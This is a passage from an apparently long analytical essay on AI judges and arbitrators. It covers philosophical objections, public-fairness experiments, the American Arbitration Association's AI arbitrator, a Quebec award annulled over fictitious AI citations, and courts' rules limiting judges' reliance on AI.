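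When Volokh wrote in 2019, no program came close to passing his test. Current models could probably pass it on some short problems with settled facts, since GPT-5's reasons in the Kansas accident case were sound in every run. His argument is now a practical proposal, so critics can't answer it just by saying that the software doesn't exist.

### People who get no hearing

Volokh expects software to make courts more accessible to poor and middle-class people. This argument is strong because many people's only realistic alternative to a robot judge is to have no judge at all. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opposes replacing judges but gives figures that support the argument. The OECD estimates that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the law, and the courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil.

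Suppose 1,000 landlords each wrongly keep a $600 deposit. Going to court takes time and money, so only 60 tenants sue. Judges decide 95% of cases correctly, so 57 tenants get their money. If 500 tenants instead use a free website where software decides 85% of cases correctly, 425 get their money, even though the software's error rate is three times the judges'.

But suppose 200 tenants who did damage their apartments also use the website. The software will wrongly order 30 of their landlords to pay. Hardly any of those landlords would have faced a claim before, and they didn't choose the software. The access argument is therefore strongest when the party that might wrongly lose is the business that chose the software, as when a store refunds a customer.

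The argument also assumes that governments would keep their existing courts. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the law professor Frank Pasquale worries that they wouldn't, and imagines them selling off their downtown courthouses and keeping only a "rump judicial system". Poor people might then have to use software for disputes that a judge would once have heard, while companies paid for private human arbitrators.

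### Four worries about the legal system

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) raises four concerns about AI judges: incomprehensibility, datafication, disillusionment and alienation. Most are about what would happen to the legal system over time, so showing that software decides today's cases well doesn't answer them.

People may not be able to understand how an AI judge reached its decision, a problem known as incomprehensibility. But many people can't follow a human judge's opinion either, and a language model can rewrite its own opinion in plain words and answer questions about it. These explanations help only if the stated reasons actually produced the decision, which a court would have to test.

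Datafication is the tendency to favor whatever the system can easily record, and to repeat the patterns in past cases. Language models have weakened the first concern, because they can read a letter or a notebook as well as a payroll entry, but the second remains. Courts sometimes change the law by accepting an argument that has lost many times before. Software that predicts decisions from old cases would reject that argument again. A court could let anyone who asks for a change in the law go straight to a human judge.

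Software could cause disillusionment, a loss of faith in the law, by exposing how arbitrary human judges are. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. People who learn this have good reason to lose some faith. It would be odd to keep such judges to protect public confidence in them, and the better response is to fix the inconsistency.

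Alienation is the most convincing of the four. If software decides nearly everything, citizens may stop seeing the law as something they take part in, and fewer lawyers will learn to judge. Tasioulas adds that people would then be less able to criticize the software. Most citizens already take no part in judging apart from jury service, but a country needs only a few thousand practiced judges to keep the skill alive, and it could lose them within a generation. This is a reason to keep people deciding a fair share of every kind of case, including the easy ones new judges learn on.

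### Someone who answers for the decision

Pasquale's main argument is that whoever imposes a prison stay or the loss of benefits should take responsibility for it and be able to feel what it would be like, whereas a robot can look sorry without being sorry. In all but trivial or routine cases, he thinks people should be able to explain themselves to a human decision-maker, receive an explanation of the decision and appeal it. He also cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two colleagues that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields".

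Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Before a British Columbia tribunal, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal member rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

The best reply is that human judges don't bear much responsibility in practice. An American judge is immune from damages for her rulings, even malicious ones. Someone wronged by a ruling needs a reversal and perhaps compensation, and the state can provide both when software made the mistake.

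But compensation doesn't replace a person's ability to refuse. Terry Carney, the Australian tribunal member, kept ruling that Robodebt's averages proved nothing, but the government went on using them. Software that the government had set up to accept averages would have accepted them every time.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue for what they call role-reversibility, which means that a judge must be someone who could have stood in the judged person's place. In a democracy, as Pasquale quotes them, citizens are "collectively responsible for judgment", so a judge should be able to say that she also lives under the limits she enforces. Software doesn't live under those limits, because it can't go to prison or lose its home. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility would be valuable even if it didn't improve accuracy.

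The argument fits criminal jury trials very well. Jurors are ordinary residents who could later become defendants, so a harsh law threatens them too.

The argument fits many other courts poorly. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a judge with a secure salary is very unlikely to need Ana Ruiz's housing benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that shared membership in a community matters more than the actual odds of a judge ending up in the same position, but an asylum seeker isn't yet a member and surely deserves a fair judge as much as anyone. Their argument seems to support human judgment most strongly for punishment, and only weakly for a contract dispute between two companies.

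### The value of the process

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the process matters in itself. He compares judges to the two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves by trial and error and gives orders without explanation, while the other treats free people, explaining the illness and persuading the patient to accept the cure. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the second treats the patient as someone who can reason.

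Tasioulas thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's ability to reason about what to do. People read the law, plan around it and expect officials to apply it. He argues that replacing a judge with software would damage three things this respect requires.

One is explanation. Tasioulas wants the legal reason for a decision to be what actually caused it. He mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, mostly correctly, by whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a program that predicts patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. A court that decided cases this way might usually reach the lawful result, but it wouldn't be applying the law. Volokh asks only that an AI judge's opinion support the result, and he deliberately avoids claiming that it would explain why the AI decided as it did.

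Another is answerability. A human judge commits herself to the law and stands behind each ruling, so a losing party has someone to hold to account. Tasioulas grants that the people who design and install software are answerable too. But they answer for the system as a whole, and many of its rulings will surprise them. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that criminal offenders preferred a human judge even when they knew that the judge might make more errors. (Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm.)

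The last is reciprocity. At a trial, the citizen explains why her conduct was lawful, and the judge weighs her argument under a law that binds them both. Each recognizes the other as a reasoning person. Tasioulas thinks current software can't do this, because it can't question whether its goals are worth having.

Tasioulas's critics can reply that he compares software with an ideal judge, when a real one may have five minutes for a case, decide on instinct and find reasons afterward. He accepts that this needs investigation, but answers that a human judge can at least aspire to do better. That aspiration does little for someone whose judge fell short. His argument also concerns appeal judges specifically, and he admits that large gains in consistency or speed could outweigh the losses he describes. He wants courts to consider each use of software separately. His reasons carry far more weight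 in a murder appeal than in a dispute over a late parcel.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 that the case for a legal right to a human decision is weak. He said most complaints about machines also apply to people. Human judges can be biased and hard to understand. Chen and colleagues quote his view that judicial discretion "has had dismaying and socially destructive effects". Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that its makers have properly tested and adjusted.

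This is a good answer to anyone who wants a human judge for the sake of accuracy or openness. It is less effective against Tasioulas's objection, because a decision can be accurate even if nobody answers for it. Huq's right would also be hard for most people to use. A litigant knows whether she saw a judge, but she can't tell whether a system is well calibrated unless an independent tester publishes the results.

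### What people think of robot judges

These arguments all depend on assumptions about how people would react to a robot judge. Chen and colleagues tested some of these assumptions on large samples of Americans, who read a story about a man named John Smith and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants and used three stories, in all of which Smith lost. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he asked for bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faced 5 to 15 years in prison for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

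The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. At a hearing before the algorithm, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Second experiment |
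|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Smith gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm about as fair as a human judge when the algorithm offered a hearing and an understandable decision and the judge offered neither.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a court could also offer both with a human judge. Giving Smith a hearing raised the ratings of both the judge and the algorithm, but the algorithm still trailed by about 0.65 points. The finding is useful mainly where people now get a rushed decision on paper, as many benefits claimants do.

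The gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm was about the same for a camera refund as for a prison sentence. That is surprising, because one would expect people to insist on a human judge when ten years of someone's life are at stake. The type of dispute affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. On average, participants rated the human arbitrator in the camera case about 3.6 and the algorithm that sentenced Smith to the maximum 15 years about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have believed Smith about the smudge.

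The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Only 12% came from doubts that the algorithm understood Smith's perspective, and 2% from a feeling that he had no voice. These percentages rest on assumptions that nobody can check, but they suggest that better software could narrow the gap. Convincing people of its accuracy might not be easy, though, because the stories had already described the algorithm as highly accurate and many participants apparently didn't believe it.

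The experiments took place before most people had talked to a capable language model. The participants also had no stake in the cases they read about, so their views may differ from those of someone in a cell awaiting a decision.

### Fair in appearance

A procedure can seem fair without being fair. A benefits website could have a friendly voice listen to a claimant for twenty minutes, thank her and delete the recording, and she might well rate it highly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing hearings that change nothing and soothing explanations that are untrue. In eBay's automatic first appeal, the buyer thought that someone had considered her reasons, but this was harmless because she won.

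When software decides cases, a court can check whether hearings affect the decisions by rerunning a few hundred cases without the transcripts. If no decisions change, the hearings are only a formality.

Legitimacy differs from perceived fairness because it concerns whether the decider has the right to decide. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses the word to mean a widespread belief, among the people under a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Good performance doesn't guarantee that belief. Social media companies gave billions of people a new way to publish, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Many of the firms responded with court-like procedures, such as Facebook's board of outsiders. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't show why the company should have the power to make them.

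Abiri's definition still depends on what people believe, and a whole population can be wrong about its courts. A lawyer also needs to ask whether the decider's power has a proper basis in law or in the parties' agreement.

### The right to an independent tribunal

In Europe, the legal basis for resolving a dispute without a human decider has to satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when their civil rights or a criminal charge against them is being decided. It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, presumably because the drafters in 1950 saw no need to specify that.

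The European Court of Human Rights doesn't appear to have ruled on whether software can decide cases. Its 2020 judgment on the appointment of Icelandic appeal judges suggests that software would have trouble qualifying as a tribunal. The court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, for both technical competence and moral integrity. Engineers can test software for competence, but it isn't clear what moral integrity would mean for a program.

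Independence may be the more important requirement in practice. A human judge is independent partly because the government can't easily dismiss her or tell her how to rule. Suppose a ministry that pays disability benefits also runs the software that decides appeals about them. The ministry could then change the software if too many claimants won. Even if the software were accurate today, a claimant could reasonably object that her opponent controls the judge. A court service would at least need to own the software and approve every change.

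Article 6 doesn't require a tribunal to make the first decision. In 1984 the court considered the case of Öztürk, a driver whom a German administrative office had fined over a traffic accident. It accepted that officials may punish minor offenses as long as the person can take the matter to a proper tribunal. By the same reasoning, software could probably make the first decision about a parking penalty or a small debt.

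### Consent in the small print

People can agree to give up a court hearing, as they do in arbitration. If two companies with lawyers agree to let software settle a dispute about a late delivery, it is hard to see who would have grounds to object. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some cases, and Volokh considers arbitration a good place to test AI judges.

Consent in a standard contract is worth much less. A customer who clicks "I agree" usually hasn't read the terms, can't change them and doesn't know what any future dispute will be about. The company also chooses the software. If one vendor's program finds for companies in 70% of disputes and another's in 50%, the first vendor will probably sell more, even if neither vendor meant to be unfair.

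The Strasbourg court took a similar view in the case of the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, who had to accept sports arbitration to compete. In 2018 it held that she hadn't agreed freely, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. The arbitrators therefore had to meet the standards of Article 6, and they had breached them by refusing her a public hearing.

American courts are much more willing to enforce such clauses against customers and workers. Under the EU's 2013 directive on consumer disputes, an agreement to use an out-of-court process doesn't bind a consumer if she made it before the dispute arose and it would stop her from suing. The same rule would be sensible for robot judges everywhere, because a customer who already has a broken camera has a real choice between a free answer from software tomorrow and a hearing in six months.

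Consent to a marketplace's terms can still lend some legitimacy to a decision made without a human if the sums are small and the parties remain free to go to court. eBay's buyers gave up very little by agreeing to use its system.

Governments have even less claim to rely on consent. Ana Ruiz, for example, can't switch to another housing agency. Pasquale imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program monitor their social media and end their benefits, with no appeal, when it classifies them as fit for work.

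Many claimants would have good reason to sign. Suppose the benefit is $1,000 a month, and each year the program wrongly cuts off 100 of the 10,000 people who signed. A claimant who signs gains $20 a month, or $240 a year, and runs a 1% risk of losing $12,000, an average loss of $120. She comes out ahead on average, yet 100 disabled people lose their income with no way to get it back. The state might also come to suspect anyone who refused to sign. Pasquale thinks courts should reject such bargains even if they leave claimants better off on average, and the example supports him, because people who need an extra $20 badly enough to sign are the ones who can least afford to lose the $1,000.

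### An appeal to a person

A right of appeal to a human judge answers several of the objections. Someone takes responsibility, the loser can reason with a person, and Article 6 is easier to satisfy. Software could then decide most cases, and a judge would make the final decision in any that a party cares enough to contest.

A right to a human appeal protects people with larger claims much better than people with small ones. Suppose an appeal takes two hours, and the loser values her time at $25 an hour, or $50 in total. Appealing a $100 dispute is worthwhile only if she has a better than even chance of winning, while for a $600 dispute, any chance better than one in twelve is enough. A company that wrongly keeps $40 from each of 50,000 customers may therefore never face an appeal. Letting those customers bring a joint appeal would help.

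The appeal judge must also decide the case afresh. The usual reason for deferring on the facts is that the first judge heard the witnesses, and that reason mostly disappears if the first judge was a program. If the appeal judge defers anyway, no person ever decides the facts of the loser's case.

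## How much of a ruling may a judge or arbitrator leave to AI?

Courts and arbitration bodies mostly say that AI may assist the decision-maker but may not decide. That leaves open where assistance ends and whether anyone else can tell. If software reads the file and writes the decision, a judge can sign it without having decided the case. The losing party won't know from the document whether the judge thought hard about it or only glanced at the last page.

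### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties have a private person decide their dispute instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, is normally final. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit, now openly shares this work between a person and a program. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association launched the program on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both parties must opt in. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* reports that the association trained the program on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 of its construction cases, then refined it with examples labeled by experts.

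Suppose a subcontractor says a builder owes her $80,000 for extra drywall work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she files a short claim and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, she gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract calls for it. If he agrees, she has ten business days to file her evidence and arguments, he has ten to answer, and she has ten more to reply.

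The software summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. It also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, though a party can object to her for reasons such as bias. She edits the software's summary of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis. The software then drafts an award, for example $50,000 to the subcontractor. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before she signs. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and after that she can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

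*AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page for prospective users, says that "only the human arbitrator decides the case", but under the rules both parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision". These descriptions are compatible if the arbitrator works through the file herself. If she approves nearly everything the software proposes, the software is in effect deciding the case.

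Letting the parties correct the summaries is a good safeguard, because choosing what to leave out of a summary is part of judging. But the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, where a plausible legal mistake is most likely. Some California judges publish a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. The association could do the same with its drafts. This would add perhaps a week and tempt parties to reargue the whole case. But the party about to lose has the best reason to look for a mistake and can't appeal on the merits afterward.

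### Claimed savings and actual cases

The association claims that the process costs 35–45% less than its usual documents-only arbitration and takes 20–25% less time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a larger time saving of roughly 40–50%, from 60 to 75 days down to 30 to 45. The parties would have to file early to meet that schedule, because faster software doesn't shorten the time the rules allow for filings, which is 40 business days, or eight weeks.

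*The AI Arbitrator* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) reports that the program had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association has since extended the program to commercial disputes. It describes its savings figures as "early results", but its page doesn't give the number of cases the program has handled, so users can't tell how large a sample the figures come from.

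Some of the savings presumably come from paying the arbitrator for fewer hours, but her review is less useful when she has less time for it. If $1,500 of the $2,500 goes to an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, she has three hours to read both sides' evidence, the parties' comments and the draft. That may be enough for a dispute about one unpaid invoice, but it is much too little for a thick file about who delayed a building project.

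In March 2026 the association also launched a simulator that gives a party a predicted decision based on its own documents. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. This could encourage settlements by showing an overconfident subcontractor that her case is weak. It could also let her rewrite her argument until the simulator predicts a win, and then file that version. Lawyers already rehearse their arguments before colleagues, but the simulator would let her test hers against the same reasoning that will be used to draft the ruling.

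The association expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes, where consent would mean much less if it came from a clause in a company's small print.

### Five authorities that did not exist

In Quebec, an arbitrator used AI without any such rules, and the Superior Court set aside his award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

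Centre de Santé Osman, a care home, had agreed to take patients from a public health authority in Montreal. It wanted about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, saying that it had beds ready during that time but received no pay. The authority refused in August 2021 and again that autumn. Under a national agreement, the home or ARIHQ, the association representing it, had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. ARIHQ gave notice on August 1, 2024, nearly three years later.

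The agreement let the parties choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim the next month because the notice was late. The home and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because Quebec's civil code forbids contracts from changing the statutory time limit for suing, which is three years for breach of contract. Jeanniot answered that the 90-day limit was a different kind of deadline, citing a law professor's article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award.

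None of the five authorities existed. The case numbers given for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The reference given for the arbitration award resembled that of a real ruling, which involved a 30-day deadline. But that deadline came from the labor code, and Jeanniot had cited the award for a deadline set by contract. He cited no other authorities for his own reasoning. The genuine authorities appeared only where he summarized the parties' arguments.

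### Why the court called it delegation

Justice Martin Sheehan could not set the award aside on its merits, because Quebec's courts may not review the merits of an arbitration award, even a legally weak one. He also rejected the argument about the civil code, noting that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract requiring a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Jeanniot could have cited that decision, and his result may well have been right.

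A court can, however, set aside an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan held that this procedure includes having the chosen arbitrator make the decision and write the reasons. Parties pick an arbitrator for her expertise and integrity, and they are entitled to her judgment. A judge who tries to justify a first impression in writing sometimes discovers that it is wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, partly so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. And he thought delegating this work to AI would damage public confidence in arbitration.

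Because every authority cited was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his power and given up checking the result. The health authority had argued that this conclusion required expert evidence, but Sheehan disagreed because anyone could look up the citations. In April 2026 he gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The ruling allows arbitrators to use clerks, research assistants, translators and lawyers' notes, and to consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for writing the decision. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using reliable AI tools. He said an award with false references or AI drafting could still be upheld if the AI played a minimal part or the issue was minor. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, how far it damaged the process and how much it affected the award.

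Jeanniot has given a different account. Mayer Brown reports that he told Global Arbitration Review he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, he delegated the citations but made the decision himself. Fake citations show that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence about who decided the case.

The annulment is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the parties were owed reasons and got false ones. They were entitled to have Jeanniot look for authorities himself. He might have found the 120-day case and become more confident, or found nothing and changed his mind.

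### An accurate draft that nobody read

Suppose the $50,000 drywall award is correct and every citation in it is real, but the arbitrator signs it without opening the file. By Sheehan's reasoning, this is a clearer case of delegation than Jeanniot's. The parties didn't get the judgment of the arbitrator they chose, and she never tested a first impression by writing.

But Sheehan also asked how the breach affected the award, and his answer relied on the fake cases. A builder who challenges a flawless award would have trouble showing that the breach changed the outcome. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* argues that AI drafting would not by itself have voided the award if Jeanniot had verified his authorities. That is probably right about an arbitrator who checks a draft carefully, but it leaves open whether an award should stand if the arbitrator never read the draft.

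A court should also set aside an AI-drafted award that the arbitrator never read. The court can't tell whether the delegation changed the outcome, because the arbitrator made no decision of her own to compare with the draft. Requiring the challenger to prove that it did would make complete delegation harder to challenge than partial delegation, which can't be right.

The limit may depend on the country. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, and the law firm Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if AI had in fact decided the case. In England, the challenger must show substantial injustice, meaning that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion if the case had been handled properly. An English court might therefore uphold an award the arbitrator never read, if it was correct.

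Sheehan's argument rests on what the parties agreed to. This gives the association's process an advantage, because parties who use the AI arbitrator have agreed to a preliminary decision by software. They have also agreed that a person will review and validate it, so an arbitrator who signs drafts without reading them would still break the rules, though the builder would find this hard to prove.

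### A suspicion about Roblox

In January 2025 Michael Saydah, an arbitrator with the American Arbitration Association, ruled for the video game company Valve in a dispute with John LaPaglia. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He tried to prove that Saydah had relied on AI, but he had no fake precedents as evidence.

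The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reprints both sides' arguments. LaPaglia complained that the award contained facts that weren't in evidence, such as a statement that Roblox, a children's game platform, had done well with horror content. His lawyer's law clerk asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI had written it. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by SVAMC, a Silicon Valley arbitration center, LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator, Saydah, had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The 29-page award came out 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays.

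Valve replied that the only evidence offered of AI drafting was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph, and that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for citations that AI had made up. LaPaglia's request also attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that doesn't contain it. In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case without ruling on the AI claim, because the amount in dispute wasn't more than $75,000, as federal court required.

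ChatGPT's opinion deserves almost no weight, because language models are poor at recognizing machine-written text. The timing shows at most that Saydah worked quickly. The Roblox sentence is better evidence that something went wrong, but people also put half-remembered facts into their opinions. LaPaglia might have had a simpler complaint without mentioning AI, because it is unfair for an arbitrator to rely on facts that neither side had a chance to answer, wherever those facts came from.

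A similar challenge would be harder under the AI arbitration rules, because the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, and the arbitrator is the only witness who knows whether she read the draft. Such promises are common in arbitration and keep losing parties from harassing arbitrators.

### A risk score that may not decide

Judges faced a version of this problem before language models could write opinions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, the commercial risk score, rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

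The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Reports that include a score must also warn the judge of its limits, such as that the formula is secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual.

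The warnings are sensible, but the demand for independent reasons is easy to meet. Nearly every defendant at sentencing has a serious charge or a criminal record that could justify a range of sentences. Suppose a judge would have given four years, but sees a high risk score and gives six. He can defend the six years by citing the defendant's record, and may sincerely believe that the record was the reason. The requirement can therefore expose a judge who has no other reason for the sentence, but not one who has other reasons and was still swayed by the score. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but almost any judge would say the same.

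### Immune from a lawsuit, open to appeal

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to make a ruling, with no human thought. Judges are immune from damages only for judicial acts, and he argued that a ruling made this way isn't one. On August 12, 2026, the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. According to Reason, she held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the state judge was immune even if the allegation, which has not been proven, was true.

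Immunity only determines whether a litigant can sue the judge. It exists so that judges can decide cases without worrying about who might sue them. It doesn't make a ruling valid, and the litigant could still appeal in the state courts, ask a higher court for an order correcting the judge, or file a disciplinary complaint.

The appellant's chances would depend on what kind of question the AI had answered. If it interpreted a contract, the appeal court would read the contract afresh and would probably uphold a correct interpretation whoever wrote it. Sheehan allowed for this in the Quebec case, noting that where a court reviews the decision itself, a ruling without error might stand despite a flaw in the procedure.

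Appeal courts defer to a trial judge on a prison sentence or a custody order because she had discretion and used it after seeing the people involved. If she left the decision to AI instead of using her discretion, they have nothing to defer to. American appeal courts already treat a failure to exercise discretion as an error. Appeal courts should send such a case back for a person to decide, even if the result looks reasonable.

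A court might sensibly be stricter about AI use with arbitrators than with trial judges. A trial judge's overreliance on AI does less lasting harm when an appeal judge can correct the result. No court will correct the legal mistakes in an ordinary arbitration award, so the parties' main protection is the arbitrator's own attention.

### What court systems tell their judges

Several court systems have similarly worded rules that bar AI from deciding cases. A policy issued by China's Supreme People's Court in December 2022 bars AI from replacing judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for the judgment, and can stop using the software at any time. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which Sheehan quoted, likewise forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, whatever its capabilities.

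These prohibitions rest on the view that a judge's legitimacy depends on her making the decision herself. Software that made fewer mistakes would therefore not be a reason to lift them, unless people came to reject that view.

India's Supreme Court published 57 much more detailed draft regulations on June 3, 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls them the most granular attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI. Under the draft, AI must stay "strictly subservient to human judgment", and the human decision-maker alone is accountable. On July 2, the court condemned two company law tribunals for relying on AI-invented material "as if it were a precedent", and held that AI may only aid adjudication.

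In July 2026 Abu Dhabi's judicial department announced an AI platform for making court decisions under full human observation and review, which it called the first of its kind in the world. According to *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026), a Russian report of the state news agency's announcement, the department will introduce the platform over 18 months and expects faster, more consistent rulings. Full review limits how much time the platform can save. If a judge needs two hours to review a case properly and half an hour to write the ruling, a program that writes it instantly saves only a fifth of her time. To save more, she would have to spend less time on the review.

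A judge may also feel pressure to follow software that she is formally free to ignore. China's policy supports programs that warn courts when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. The policy lets judges disregard the warnings, but a judge who expects a supervisor to see one has a reason to rule in line with the similar cases.

A rule that lists what a judge must do herself would be more useful than a phrase such as "in aid of adjudication", which leaves unclear whether she may sign a good draft after reading it once. The rule could require her to read the parties' main arguments and the evidence they dispute, write down a provisional result before she sees any draft, and look up every authority that the ruling depends on. AI could then do almost anything else, including most of the writing. Recording a provisional result first is meant to guard against automation bias, and a paragraph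 of notes would be enough. Writing only notes gives up some of the benefit that Sheehan saw in writing full reasons, but a judge regains some of it when she has to defend her notes against a well-argued draft.

### Can anyone check from outside?

Invented authorities exposed Jeanniot's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance without such an obvious sign. A program that looks up each citation before printing it would remove that sign, and would probably make arbitrators more willing to trust the draft. Courts that look only for fake cases will miss people who hand over the whole decision to software that cites real ones.

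Official assurances don't help much either. The health authority in the Quebec case cited decisions in which Canada's Federal Court had rejected complaints about Chinook, a tool for processing immigration files. Sheehan answered that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. He also quoted the immigration department's statement that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, doesn't use AI to make decisions and only displays information more conveniently. That is a good reason to treat Chinook differently from a language model. But the department also said that its officers always review everything an applicant submits, and this statement of policy can't show what an officer did with a particular file.

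Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A bare statement that the judge used AI soon becomes useless, because nearly every ruling will carry one. It would be more informative for her to name the tool and say what she used it for and whether she had reached a view before she saw its answer. Even then, honest arbitrators could be worse off under a disclosure rule, because describing their use of AI gives the losing party something to attack that he wouldn't have if they kept quiet. Courts could reduce this problem by presuming that an arbitrator made her own decision if she saved her records and used AI only in ways the parties had approved.

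Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. For the drywall case, the record might include the arbitrator's early notes, her instructions to the software, its draft, and every change she made. If she had settled on about $50,000 before the draft arrived because one work order was unsigned, and then cut $4,000 from the draft after finding an invoice counted twice, the record would be strong evidence that she decided the case. If the log shows instead that she opened a 12-page draft at 4:52 and signed it at 4:55, she can't have read it carefully.

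Such records are better evidence of neglect than of attention. A file can stay open for two hours while nobody reads it, and anyone who knows that a court may check can change a few commas. The records would also expose deliberations that arbitrators have to keep secret. An arbitration body could store them under seal, and a judge could examine them privately when a party finds a concrete warning sign, such as a fake case or a fact that nobody put in evidence. LaPaglia's Roblox sentence would count as such a sign, but ChatGPT's opinion of that sentence would not.

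A whole program is much easier to check than a single ruling. The law firm Travers Smith observes that parties would want to know in each case whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The American Arbitration Association could at least publish how often its arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded, not counting edits to the wording.

A low rate wouldn't show whether the arbitrators were really examining the cases, so the association could also repeat the Wisconsin bail experiment. With the parties' consent, it would hide the software's analysis and draft in a random tenth of cases until the arbitrator had decided. Suppose arbitrators reach the same result as the software in 97% of cases when they see its draft first, and in 80% when they don't. The draft would then be changing the outcome in about one case in six. A subcontractor deciding whether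 to opt in would learn more from that figure than from a promise that a human always decides.

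## When should the law make people follow the computer?

Rules for judges and arbitrators are mostly meant to stop them from relying too heavily on software. Some laws instead require people to follow a computer even when they disagree with it. Airline pilots have worked under such a rule since 2003, and Kentucky imposed a weaker version on its judges in 2011.

### Bias against machines

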